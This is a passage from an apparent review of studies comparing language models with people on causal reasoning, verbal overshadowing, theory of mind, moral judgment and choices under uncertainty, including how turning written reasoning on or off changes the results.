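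There is good evidence that the human errors were not random guesses. A second group of people retried the questions they had got wrong, and the correlation between accuracy on the first and second attempts was 0.60. Simple measures of how often words occur together did not explain the pattern of errors either.

The answer key causes more difficulty. In one item, Ali bumps a wine glass, the wine spills on the floor, and people are asked where the glass was standing. The keyed answer is the floor, but 73 per cent of people chose the table, and wine from a glass on a table can easily end up on the floor. In another item, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close by. The keyed answer is that the ball is still close to Ali, but fewer than 10 per cent of people agreed. People who disagreed with the key may have pictured the event well but made a different assumption about how far the wine or the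 ball would travel.

The soup items have a similar problem. A reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the soup, because people seldom mention a stove for no reason. That inference needs a fairly rich model of kitchens and storytelling. It could also depend on the food, if a bowl of stew on the table suggests dinner and a carton of broth suggests cooking. A world model that fills in unstated details would then also be sensitive to content, so the behavioural results would not distinguish it from pattern matching.

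People might also have a suitable world model but fail to use it fully. Studdiford and Lupyan mention the possibility that people reason from models with limited time, memory and computation, before setting out their own explanation. The study did not require participants to think hard. Asking some of them to write out their reasoning before choosing would help separate the two explanations. Studdiford and Lupyan collected written justifications in their retest, but only after people had answered. If writing first brought people close to DeepSeek-R1's 90 per cent, pattern matching would be a better description of how people answer such questions casually than of how they reason when they try.

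People may also have gone over a scenario several times before pressing a key, which a model limited to one forward pass could not do. People and models made similar errors, which suggests that many people did not do this or that it made little difference, but the accuracy scores alone cannot show which.

### Human fit across 258 experiments

Studdiford and Lupyan's results come from a single kind of task. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is much broader, comparing 50 models with people on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. The experiments cover physical and causal reasoning, moral judgment, the interpretation of language and beliefs about other people's minds. AI agents converted each experiment into a standard format, and researchers checked the result against the original, so that people and models would see closely matched instructions and response options.

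For each experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated R-squared, the square of the correlation between the model's average responses and people's. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, at 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on experiments with images and 0.43 on those with video.

The human reference on text is 0.93. To obtain it, Wu and colleagues split the participants in each experiment into random halves and measured the correlation, r, between the halves. Half a sample gives noisier averages than a full one, so they corrected the figure before squaring it:

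corrected r = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.93, for example, the corrected value is 1.86 / 1.93 ≈ 0.96, and its square is about 0.93. This standard is demanding because both halves took part in the same experiment. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the original ones with an R-squared of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same 15, so the gap between the model and people is smaller by this standard but still large. Noisy human data and mistakes in converting the experiments are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

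Memorisation of the studies does not seem to explain the successes either. Given an experiment's materials, Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper in 17 per cent of cases, but how closely it recalled the title was not significantly related to how well its judgments matched people's.

### What the default settings leave open

Wu and colleagues ran every model in its default configuration, with thinking on where it was available. The prompt asked for an answer followed by a brief reason, so a model without a thinking mode had to answer before explaining. The 50 scores therefore mix direct answers with answers that followed long reasoning.

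Early in the paper, Wu and colleagues ask whether reasoning-enabled models match people more closely, but they did not compare any model with its reasoning on and off. Their regression separates only the effects of size and release date among open-weight models. Larger models fitted people better, while newer models of the same size did no better on text. It is also unclear how to classify GPT-5.2, which does not reason by default and which the paper calls a non-thinking model in one place.

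GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, scored higher on text than GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model (0.52 against 0.47). On images, GPT-5 mini scored higher (0.47 against 0.30). The models also differ in age, size and training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

The analysis also leaves out response times. People may have had to answer quickly in some of the original experiments and had time to deliberate in others, and an average over all of them cannot show whether the models' direct answers fit better when people were hurried. The checks on the converted experiments covered timing constraints, so a later study could group the experiments by how long people had and test the models on each group, both answering directly and reasoning first.

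Human fit also includes matching how much people's responses vary, as well as their average, and a model may give nearly the same answer every time. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2 produced 72 per cent of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 per cent and Claude Opus 10 per cent. Asking a model to estimate how a group of people would respond gave a much closer match to the human spread, but that measures what the model can predict about people rather than how it responds itself.

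### When better answers are less human

Wu and colleagues reject the explanation that models fit people poorly because they have become better than people. Only 11 of the experiments had accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also tended to fit people better on experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs, with a correlation of 0.72. Most of the other experiments involve judgments with no correct answer, such as how much someone is to blame, so superior accuracy cannot explain a poor fit there.

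Their examples of large disagreements support this. In one, someone says that a new laptop cost $51, and participants judge how likely various prices are. People gave 19 per cent of the probability to exactly $51 and spread the rest over other prices, including $500 and $1,000, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 per cent to $51 in every run. In another, participants had to identify an object under a cloth, and 97 per cent of people correctly chose a bicycle, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time. The models did not outperform people in either case, since Gemini took the price too literally and both models got the object wrong.

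But the correlation is based on only 11 experiments, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.19 to 0.93. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments on which people do nearly as well as possible. They can therefore rule out superior accuracy as the main cause of poor fit in their own collection, but not in tests that people often fail.

People often fail Studdiford and Lupyan's test, which is probably why the two studies seem to disagree about capable models. A model that learns to answer an item correctly becomes more human-like if people almost always get that item right, as with the soup on the stove, but less human-like if most people get it wrong, as with the soup on the table. Whether extra accuracy improves human fit therefore depends on how many items of each kind a test contains, which researchers can check in the human data before they choose a model or a reasoning setting.

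DeepSeek-R1's 90 per cent is the figure to use for what models can do on everyday causal problems, since its reasoning is part of that ability. Gemma 4 12B is the better choice for reproducing people's answers, even though it gets 39 per cent of the items wrong. Wu and colleagues' scores also measure how closely models' answers resemble people's, and give no direct evidence about how either arrived at them. Only the experiments on attention heads bear on whether models work as people do, and they examine only the models.

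## Tasks on which deliberation makes people worse

Written reasoning usually makes a model more accurate, and in several of the studies above it also made the model less like people. But on some tasks, people do worse after putting their thoughts into words. If written reasoning also made models worse on those tasks, it would make them more like people in that respect, and a study limited to direct answers could not detect the similarity.

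Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested chain-of-thought on six tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, presented at ICML in 2025. They expect it to hurt a model's performance when verbal thinking makes people worse at the task and the limitation behind the human failure also applies to the model. For example, small differences between faces are hard to put into words, which could hinder a model as well as a person. People are also limited by a small working memory, but a model does not share this limitation if its prompt contains all the information.

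The table gives the results for GPT-4o, one of three models that took all six tests. Liu and colleagues limited direct answers to 10 tokens, which left little room for hidden reasoning.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 passes needed | 12.5 passes needed |
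| Spotting a contradiction (largest set of items) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Matching tilted glasses | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choosing the best flat (easiest choices) | 80% correct | 87% correct |

### The artificial grammar

In artificial-grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They can often do this without being able to state the rules. Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, found that people did worse if they had to verbalise. However, only some studies find that telling people to look for rules harms their performance.

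The rules are a network of points joined by one-way arrows, each labeled with a letter. Any route from the start to the finish spells a valid string. Liu and colleagues generated 100 networks of six points each. For each problem, the model received 15 valid strings and had to classify a new one as valid or invalid under the same rules. Half of the 4,400 new strings were valid, and the rest were invalid strings made by changing one letter of a valid string.

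In one problem, the examples included DGBDC, FDQXDC and FDMQUQC, and the new string was DGBDQC, which is valid. GPT-4o began its written reasoning by stating that all the examples had seven letters, though nine of the 15 were shorter, and rejected the new string for having six. Comparing neighbouring letters would have worked better. The pairs DG, GB and BD all occur in DGBDC, DQ occurs in FDQXDC, and QC occurs in FDMQUQC. A string with one wrong letter is likely to contain an unfamiliar pair, so a model that registers familiar pairs in a single forward pass can do well without stating any rule. Telling GPT-4o to reason about such pairs raised its accuracy only to 68 per cent.

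Chain-of-thought also lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Three other Llama models lost about two points each, from direct scores of 54 to 61 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scored 65.9 per cent directly and 67.7 per cent with chain-of-thought.

The study's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, comes from this task. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent on a subset of 440 problems, compared with 94.0 per cent for GPT-4o's direct answers. Liu and colleagues made this comparison because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, but it changes the model as well as the reasoning. An appendix makes it possible to separate the two. On what appears to be the same subset, GPT-4o scored 62.5 per cent with chain-of-thought, so the drop divides as follows:

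94.0 − 62.5 = 31.5 points from adding reasoning to GPT-4o

62.5 − 57.7 = 4.8 points from replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview

Most of the drop therefore occurs without changing the model, and the remaining 4.8 points could be chance. However, the subset was unusually favourable to direct answers. Over all 4,400 problems, GPT-4o lost 23.1 points.

### Faces and exceptions

Verbal overshadowing is the finding that describing something can make it harder to recognise. In the original 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery, did something else for 20 minutes, and then spent five minutes either writing a description of the robber or doing an unrelated task. Of those who described the robber, 38 per cent picked the robber out of eight similar faces, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

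The effect held up when many laboratories later repeated the experiment together, but its size depended heavily on timing. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) gives a drop of 16 points when people described the robber after a 20-minute delay, but only 4 points when they did so immediately after the video. According to Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review of how language affects perception and thought, the first estimate comes from 22 laboratories and the second from 31.

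For the model version, Liu and colleagues generated 500 sets of faces. The model saw one face and had to pick the same person out of five other faces that all fitted the same description. Chain-of-thought lowered the scores of all six models, from 44 to 30 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and from 98 to 95 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing both with and without chain-of-thought, so their results mean little.

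The models also had an easier task than the people, who had to remember the first face, because they could match it to a picture still in the prompt. A follow-up also casts doubt on the explanation that words cannot capture the differences between the faces. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 sets in which the five faces had different descriptions, so a good description should often have been enough to find the right one. Its accuracy fell from 61 per cent without chain-of-thought to 32 per cent with it, more than twice the drop on faces with matching descriptions. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect generalises, but their explanation predicts a smaller drop when the descriptions differ.

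The third task was to learn how ten vehicles were divided into two classes. One feature, such as whether the vehicle suited a cold climate, predicted the class for eight of the ten. Only the licence plate identified every vehicle. In the human experiment, which used colour instead of licence plates, people who had to explain the classifications looked for a general rule and took longer to learn the exceptions.

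The models went through the list of ten vehicles up to 15 times, with feedback after every guess. Chain-of-thought increased the average number of passes needed to learn the list from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o often failed to learn the whole list when it used chain-of-thought. It did better than with direct answers on the first pass, when every vehicle was new, but then stayed at about eight correct out of ten, the number that fitted the general rule. With direct answers, it got all ten right by the second or third pass.

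When the researchers told GPT-4o to check for matching licence plates and ignore the other features, it classified every vehicle correctly on the second pass, with or without chain-of-thought. The model could therefore learn the exceptions while reasoning, and the harm came from the strategy it adopted by default.

### Why three tasks did not show the same harm

People become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first try to explain how both could be true. In the version given to models, one statement might be "If it rains, then it is always the case that the match is cancelled", and the other "It rains, but it is not the case that the match is cancelled". On one of the three sets of items, chain-of-thought helped GPT-4o greatly and raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 56 to 82 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from people to prior knowledge,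 because the human participants had no training in logic, whereas the models had seen a great deal of it and could apply it when they had room to write. But this knowledge did not prevent losses in every model, since chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus by 3 to 8 points on all three sets and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro by about 5 points on two of them.

In the glasses task, people saw a glass of water beside an empty one of a different shape and judged how much water the empty one would need for both to start pouring when tilted to the same angle. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Chain-of-thought did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' lack of experience with movement. If a model cannot imagine tilting a glass, reasoning in words cannot disrupt that ability.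 The test also could not settle the matter, because a modest drop would have been hard to detect with only 100 four-option problems and direct answers that were right 35 to 42 per cent of the time.

The last task was to choose the best of four flats. In the original experiment, people saw 48 statements about the flats for four seconds each, and they chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. Liu and colleagues gave the models 80 statements per flat, but the models could refer back to all of them. With chain-of-thought, they could add up the advantages and disadvantages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points at each level of difficulty, while GPT-4o gained only on the easiest choices. Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after its reasoning.

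The human finding behind the flats task is doubtful. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) had 399 people choose once after deliberating and once after doing a word-search puzzle, under conditions that supporters of the effect considered ideal. They found no benefit from distraction, and their analysis of earlier experiments showed that the positive results came from small samples. If deliberation does not harm people's choices, the task fails the first of Liu and colleagues' conditions, and the models' improvement is not evidence that models differ from people.

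Liu and colleagues also tested whether human failures help predict where chain-of-thought does harm. They compared their 50 pairs of scores with 100,000 random samples of 50 from a large earlier survey of chain-of-thought, and none had as large an average drop. This supports the method, but less strongly than it may appear, because the 50 pairs came from only six tasks and were not independent of one another.

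### A shared drop and a shared process

People and models can both get worse at a task after verbalising, but the reasons can differ. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) reviews evidence that describing something shifts how people process information in a way that interferes with non-verbal skills. Describing one thing can impair memory for another, and doing a non-verbal task can reverse the impairment. Nobody has shown that a model's written reasoning causes a similar shift.

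Chain-of-thought can also make models less accurate simply by putting hundreds of tokens between the examples and the answer, whatever those tokens contain. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of problems in which a model must infer a pattern from examples and apply it to a new case. Direct answers were more accurate than chain-of-thought by an average of 5.1 points. When six models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. Moving the model's own reasoning to a position before the examples restored accuracy substantially, though not to the level of direct answers.

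Distance was not the only cause, because on two of the sets of problems, irrelevant text did less harm than reasoning, even when the text was longer. The models were poor at putting the patterns into words, and wrong rules misled them, but they often gave the right answer anyway. On one set of translation problems, they answered 16.7 per cent correctly with chain-of-thought, but inferred the rules and applied them correctly on only 5.3 per cent. Zheng and colleagues infer that the process behind direct answers continues to operate during chain-of-thought and sometimes produces the right answer when the reasoning fails.

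The control conditions also differed. In the robbery experiment, the people who did not describe the robber listed American states and their capitals instead, so both groups produced words and only the content differed. Liu and colleagues compared written reasoning with an immediate answer, so the drops in performance they found combine the effect of reasoning with the effect of writing any text before answering.

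### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Later studies have tested newer reasoning models on related tasks rather than the same six, so it is still unclear whether the original drops in score persist.

Zheng and colleagues compared three reasoning models with four ordinary models that answered directly. QwQ-32B and o1-mini averaged 14 and 19 per cent, below all four ordinary models, which scored between 23 and 28 per cent. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because they share a base model. R1 averaged 26.8 per cent after long reasoning, and V3 26.5 per cent with direct answers. R1 did worse on translating sentences into a formal notation (24 against 31 per cent) and better on visual puzzles converted into text (28 against 21 per cent). In this pair, long reasoning used far more computation and brought almost no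 overall gain, but it did not cause a general drop.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) builds on the artificial-grammar result. People pick up associations between words much as they pick up a grammar, by noticing what tends to occur together. If reasoning disrupts this kind of knowledge in models, it should weaken their automatic associations. Apsel and Jones asked models to pair words such as "career" and "family" with men's or women's names, and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotyped. They compared Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself, with thinking on and off, whereas the comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o was between two different models.

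Thinking lowered Claude's average score from 0.59 to 0.18 but did not significantly change Gemini's, which went from 0.52 to 0.49. The researchers then used words with no social content. "Cause", for example, is neutral but tends to occur near unpleasant words, and "restore" near pleasant ones. Thinking did not significantly change these associations in any model, so reasoning does not seem to disrupt learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may instead bring out values that developers trained into some models. This result limits the explanation of the grammar effect but does not contradict the effect itself, because the models learned the associations in training and the grammars from examples in the prompt.

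### Policies with surprising results

Reasoning might also seem likely to do harm when the correct answer is surprising, since a model could reason its way to the conventional view. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies, some of them counter-intuitive. For example, when Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

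Step-by-step prompting helped even on counter-intuitive findings. On the harder questions, where the model had to predict a direction, it raised accuracy on these findings from 70.0 to 83.8 per cent. That gain of 13.8 points compares with 26.7 on findings that matched common expectations. The paper calls this smaller benefit a "CoT paradox". Liu and colleagues' conditions do not predict harm here, because the study does not show that deliberation makes people worse at such questions. The only people involved were three annotators, who did not answer under different conditions.

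It is also unclear whether intuition caused the models' errors. The questions asked what would have happened without the policy, so a model that reported what the policy did would give the opposite of the right answer. Intuition should give the right answer on the obvious findings, but across all the prompts the models got only 68 per cent of those right, compared with 69 per cent of the counter-intuitive ones. Step-by-step prompting may have helped partly because it made the models keep track of the word "not". The comparison also includes only 13 obvious and eight counter-intuitive findings.

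### What direct answers alone would miss

Each human result behind Liu and colleagues' tasks is a difference between two conditions, so a model also has to be tested in two conditions, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first. An evaluator who collected only direct answers would learn that GPT-4o judges artificial grammars well and learns a list of vehicles in about three passes, but not whether the model, like people, gets worse when it verbalises. The evaluator would also conclude that GPT-4o can barely detect contradictions, although it detects almost all of them on two of the three sets when it can write first.

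The most specific resemblance between GPT-4o and people in the study also appeared only when the model wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o slowed down on the vehicles, and its score stopped rising at the number that a general rule would get right. Psychologists also explain the human failure as over-reliance on a general rule. This shared pattern is better evidence of likeness than a drop in accuracy, which could have many causes.

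Researchers who can switch a model's reasoning on and off could add a third condition, in which the model writes irrelevant text of the same length as its reasoning before it answers. This condition would most closely match that of the people who listed states and capitals.

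## Theory of mind and moral judgment with reasoning on and off

Working out what another person believes, wants or feels usually seems effortless, so written reasoning might disrupt it too. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and their standard test is a story about a false belief. Adu puts a flower in a chest and leaves for school. While Adu is away, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and goes out. When Adu comes back, where will Adu look for the flower? The right answer is the chest, because Adu did not see Lin move it. Someone who ignores Adu's point of view will say the suitcase.

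### How quickly people judge beliefs

Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, explain that such judgments ought to be fast because people need them during conversation and competition, when there is no time for slow reasoning. Infants also seem to make them. At 15 months, they look longer when someone who didn't see an object being moved reaches for its new location, as if they expected the person to try the old one. Yet children do not usually answer questions like the one about Adu correctly until they are about four. Apperly and Butterfill therefore propose two systems, one that is fast but inflexible and another that can handle any belief but takes more mental effort.

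Some evidence suggests that adults quickly track what others know. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) found that the anticipatory looks of 703 adults depended on whether the person they were watching was knowledgeable or ignorant. Tracking false beliefs may take more effort. In *Is belief reasoning automatic?* (Apperly, Riggs and colleagues, 2006), adults watched a woman mark the box that held an object and leave the room. A man then swapped the boxes. Participants took longer to judge an unexpected sentence about where she thought the object was than a sentence about where it really was. The difference disappeared in groups who knew they had to track her belief. Responses took about two seconds on average, including reading time.

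People can therefore answer a simple belief question quickly, but not every theory-of-mind test measures intuition. The tests below use verbal questions about mental states, including some about what one character thinks another thinks a third believes. In Apperly and Butterfill's terms, answering such questions requires the flexible, demanding system, so the speed of everyday mind-reading is a weak reason to test a model without written reasoning.

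### Three benchmarks with different results

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models or modes with four non-reasoning ones on three multiple-choice benchmarks. ToMBench covers beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and other mental states. In HiToM, characters move objects between containers and may deceive one another, and the questions involve up to four nested beliefs. The questions in ToMATO are about the thoughts and feelings of characters in a conversation, including what one character thinks the other thinks.

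Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning, then with it.

| Models compared | ToMBench | HiToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 79.7 → 81.8 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 79.7 → 80.3 | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 67.4 → 72.9 | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 |
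| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 75.4 → 77.5 | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 |

Scores were higher with reasoning in every pair on ToMBench, in two of the five on HiToM and in none on ToMATO. Some margins are tiny, and only the Qwen pairs compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Even the non-reasoning models may not have answered directly, because a HiToM prompt in the appendix includes an instruction to analyze step by step before answering.

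The advantage on ToMBench came largely from questions about beliefs. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these rose from 66 to 83 per cent with thinking on, while its accuracy on questions about knowledge fell from 56 to 48 per cent. Even when a model has similar accuracy in both modes, it can answer different questions correctly in each. On the HiToM questions with four nested beliefs, Qwen3-32B solved 107 with thinking on and 97 with it off, but it solved only 58 in both modes. A researcher comparing its errors with people's could therefore get quite different results depending on the mode.

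### Too much reasoning or too little room

Gong and colleagues blame long reasoning for the failures. Reasoning about other minds, unlike mathematics, offers few intermediate results that a model can check. They argue that a model that reasons for too long accumulates noise, loses track of whose perspective it is taking and may replace a correct first intuition.

Their evidence comes mainly from HiToM, where o3's accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 per cent at the highest. They also limited reasoning in open-weight models by closing the thinking block after a set number of tokens, which forced the model to answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 per cent on HiToM, compared with 48.1 per cent with unrestricted thinking and 55.8 per cent with thinking off. On ToMATO, a 1,000-token limit raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 71.4 to 72.8 per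 cent, still slightly below its score with thinking off.

But the limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for much of the HiToM result. Gong and colleagues set it at 2,048 tokens for the models that allowed a limit. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English, so some of these responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer. If so, closing the thinking block at 1,500 tokens would help by leaving room for the answer, whether or not the extra reasoning was harmful. The limit could also have affected o3, whose hidden reasoning counts towards it. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would separate the two explanations.

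Gong and colleagues also think reasoning models start from the answer options and look for reasons to choose one. When they removed the options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent and Qwen3-8B with thinking on improved from 48.1 to 62.9 per cent. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7 to 51.0 per cent. This fits their account, but the printed HiToM items list 15 containers, and a model that no longer has to consider each one may also finish sooner.

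### Claude on familiar and altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They gave psychological tests to several reasoning models and ran Claude with and without thinking. A model needed both a correct answer and a correct explanation for full marks, but could get half marks if it corrected itself when asked why.

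With thinking on or off, Claude scored 100 per cent on false-belief stories like the one about Adu and averaged about 95 per cent on the Strange Stories, which test whether a reader understands things like white lies, sarcasm and double bluffs. On the Imposing Memory test, which covers the facts of a story and characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs, it scored 100 per cent with thinking and 92 per cent without.

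The largest difference appeared on stories that look like standard tests but contain a change that should affect the answer. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman used such changes to argue that GPT-3 did not really understand beliefs. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories of this kind in case the models had seen Ullman's in training. On the 14 questions they report, Claude's scores average 71 per cent with thinking and 50 per cent without.

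In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. Claude evidently had the knowledge it needed, as de Haan and colleagues argue, but did not reliably use it in its first answer. Thinking improved Claude's performance rather than its competence.

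Thinking did not help with every change. In another story, Adu leaves the flower on top of the chest and Lin moves it to the top of the suitcase, so Adu should see it on returning. Claude scored zero with thinking on or off. Its reasoning included the phrase "classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer, the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a model has to picture the room to notice the difference, but Claude may also have relied on a familiar pattern, as models did with imitation riddles. The question is also ambiguous, because it could mean where Adu expects to find the flower before seeing it. No people answered these altered questions, so it is unclear how many would give the expected answer.

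### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. Gong and colleagues measured average accuracy on large benchmarks, while de Haan and colleagues tested whether models still succeed when a short, familiar story is changed. Their results largely agree where their test material is most similar. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on ToMBench's belief questions (90 against 81 per cent) and on HiToM questions about a single character's belief (76 against 65 per cent).

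The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference. De Haan and colleagues' questions were open or had two possible answers, and Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on HiToM when its list of options was removed. Claude with thinking on also correctly answered the most deeply nested questions in the Imposing Memory test, so the depth of the nested beliefs is probably not the whole explanation.

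The measured effect of reasoning also depends on the mix of questions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Kim and colleagues, in which o3-mini answered questions about characters with true and false beliefs. Between low and high effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent on false beliefs and fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent on true ones, so the average was 64 per cent at both settings. More reasoning apparently made the model too ready to assume that a character was mistaken, although o1 did better on true beliefs at higher effort. For a model like o3-mini, more reasoning would greatly raise the score on a benchmark with mostly false beliefs and greatly lower it on one with mostly true beliefs.

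The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they don't report opposite results for the same models on the same questions. They also don't show which mode is more human, because neither collected new answers from people.

### Responsibility and a scarce kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares models with people on moral judgment. It uses scenarios adapted from an earlier experiment, in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients differ only in that Patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly, which may have damaged B's kidneys. The study tested 12 models, seven of them with thinking both on and off.

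Hosseini and colleagues tried to reproduce the format of the human experiment. Each session stood for one participant, and the model kept its earlier questions and answers in view, much as a person would remember them. It could reply only with its choices and ratings in a fixed format, so a model with thinking off had little opportunity for hidden reasoning. The researchers mention no time limit for the human participants.

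In one part of the study, people and models rated Patient B's responsibility from 1 to 5. The last column covers only the seven models tested in both modes, while the two columns before it also include models tested in only one mode.

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning | Effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unhealthy behaviour | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.41 | +0.11 |
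| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.91 | +0.36 |
| Not being selected for the transplant | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.55 | +0.56 |

Thinking had no significant effect on the first rating but raised the other two, bringing the models' averages very close to people's. It did not bring their decisions close to people's. In another set of scenarios, where Patient B had given up the behaviour and had the same prospects as Patient A, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to Patient A. The seven models chose to decide randomly 81.5 per cent of the time with thinking off and 88.0 per cent with it on. Two models account for most of this increase. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, chose Patient A 32.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 1.7 per cent with it.

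Reasoning therefore brought the models closer to people in how they assigned responsibility, but slightly further away in how they acted on it. Hosseini and colleagues see this as a stable commitment to equal treatment. In a follow-up with five models, some models rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97 per cent of these cases, the model acknowledged the responsibility in its written reasoning and then appealed to fairness. But most models made the same choice with reasoning off, so the written argument may justify a preference they already had.

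Using the same format as for people had a larger effect than reasoning did. When the researchers asked each question separately, so that the models had no memory of earlier ones, random choices across all the models fell from 83 to 64 per cent. People in such an experiment remember earlier questions, but letting the models do so made their decisions less like people's.

Other evidence also suggests that reasoning seldom reverses a moral verdict. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking on and off. The majority verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be noise, since a model's verdicts sometimes varied within a single mode, on up to 7 scenarios. With thinking on,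 the average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the condition was hardly the same for every model. Madur did not compare the verdicts with people's.

### What one mode would have shown

DeepSeek-R1 answered just 20 per cent of questions about four nested beliefs correctly, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, answered 61 per cent correctly. Gong and colleagues might have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 cannot follow four nested beliefs if they had tested only reasoning models. With only non-reasoning models, they would have missed DeepSeek-R1's low score and underestimated how well Qwen3-8B can handle the simpler belief questions in ToMBench.

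If de Haan and colleagues had looked only at the results with thinking on, they could have reported that Claude handled every altered story except those in which the object stayed in plain sight. If they had looked only at the results with thinking off, they would have found that Claude passes the classic tests but often fails when the story changes, much as Ullman found with GPT-3.

Hosseini and colleagues would have found a strong preference for random allocation with reasoning on or off, but their explanation for it might have depended on the setting. Without reasoning, the models held Patient B less responsible than people did for the kidney failure and for missing the transplant, so general leniency could have explained the models' reluctance to penalise B. With reasoning, the models' responsibility ratings matched people's but their decisions still did not, which makes leniency a much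 less likely explanation.

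## Choices under uncertainty and simulated participants

In Hosseini and colleagues' study, reasoning brought the models' views on responsibility close to people's, but their decisions still differed considerably from people's. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. Longer reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions but only somewhat better at gathering evidence.

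### A game with one biased button

The player sees four buttons. One shows red 90 per cent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Only that final answer counts. In each round every button has an even chance of being hidden, though at least one stays visible, so players cannot always press the button they suspect.

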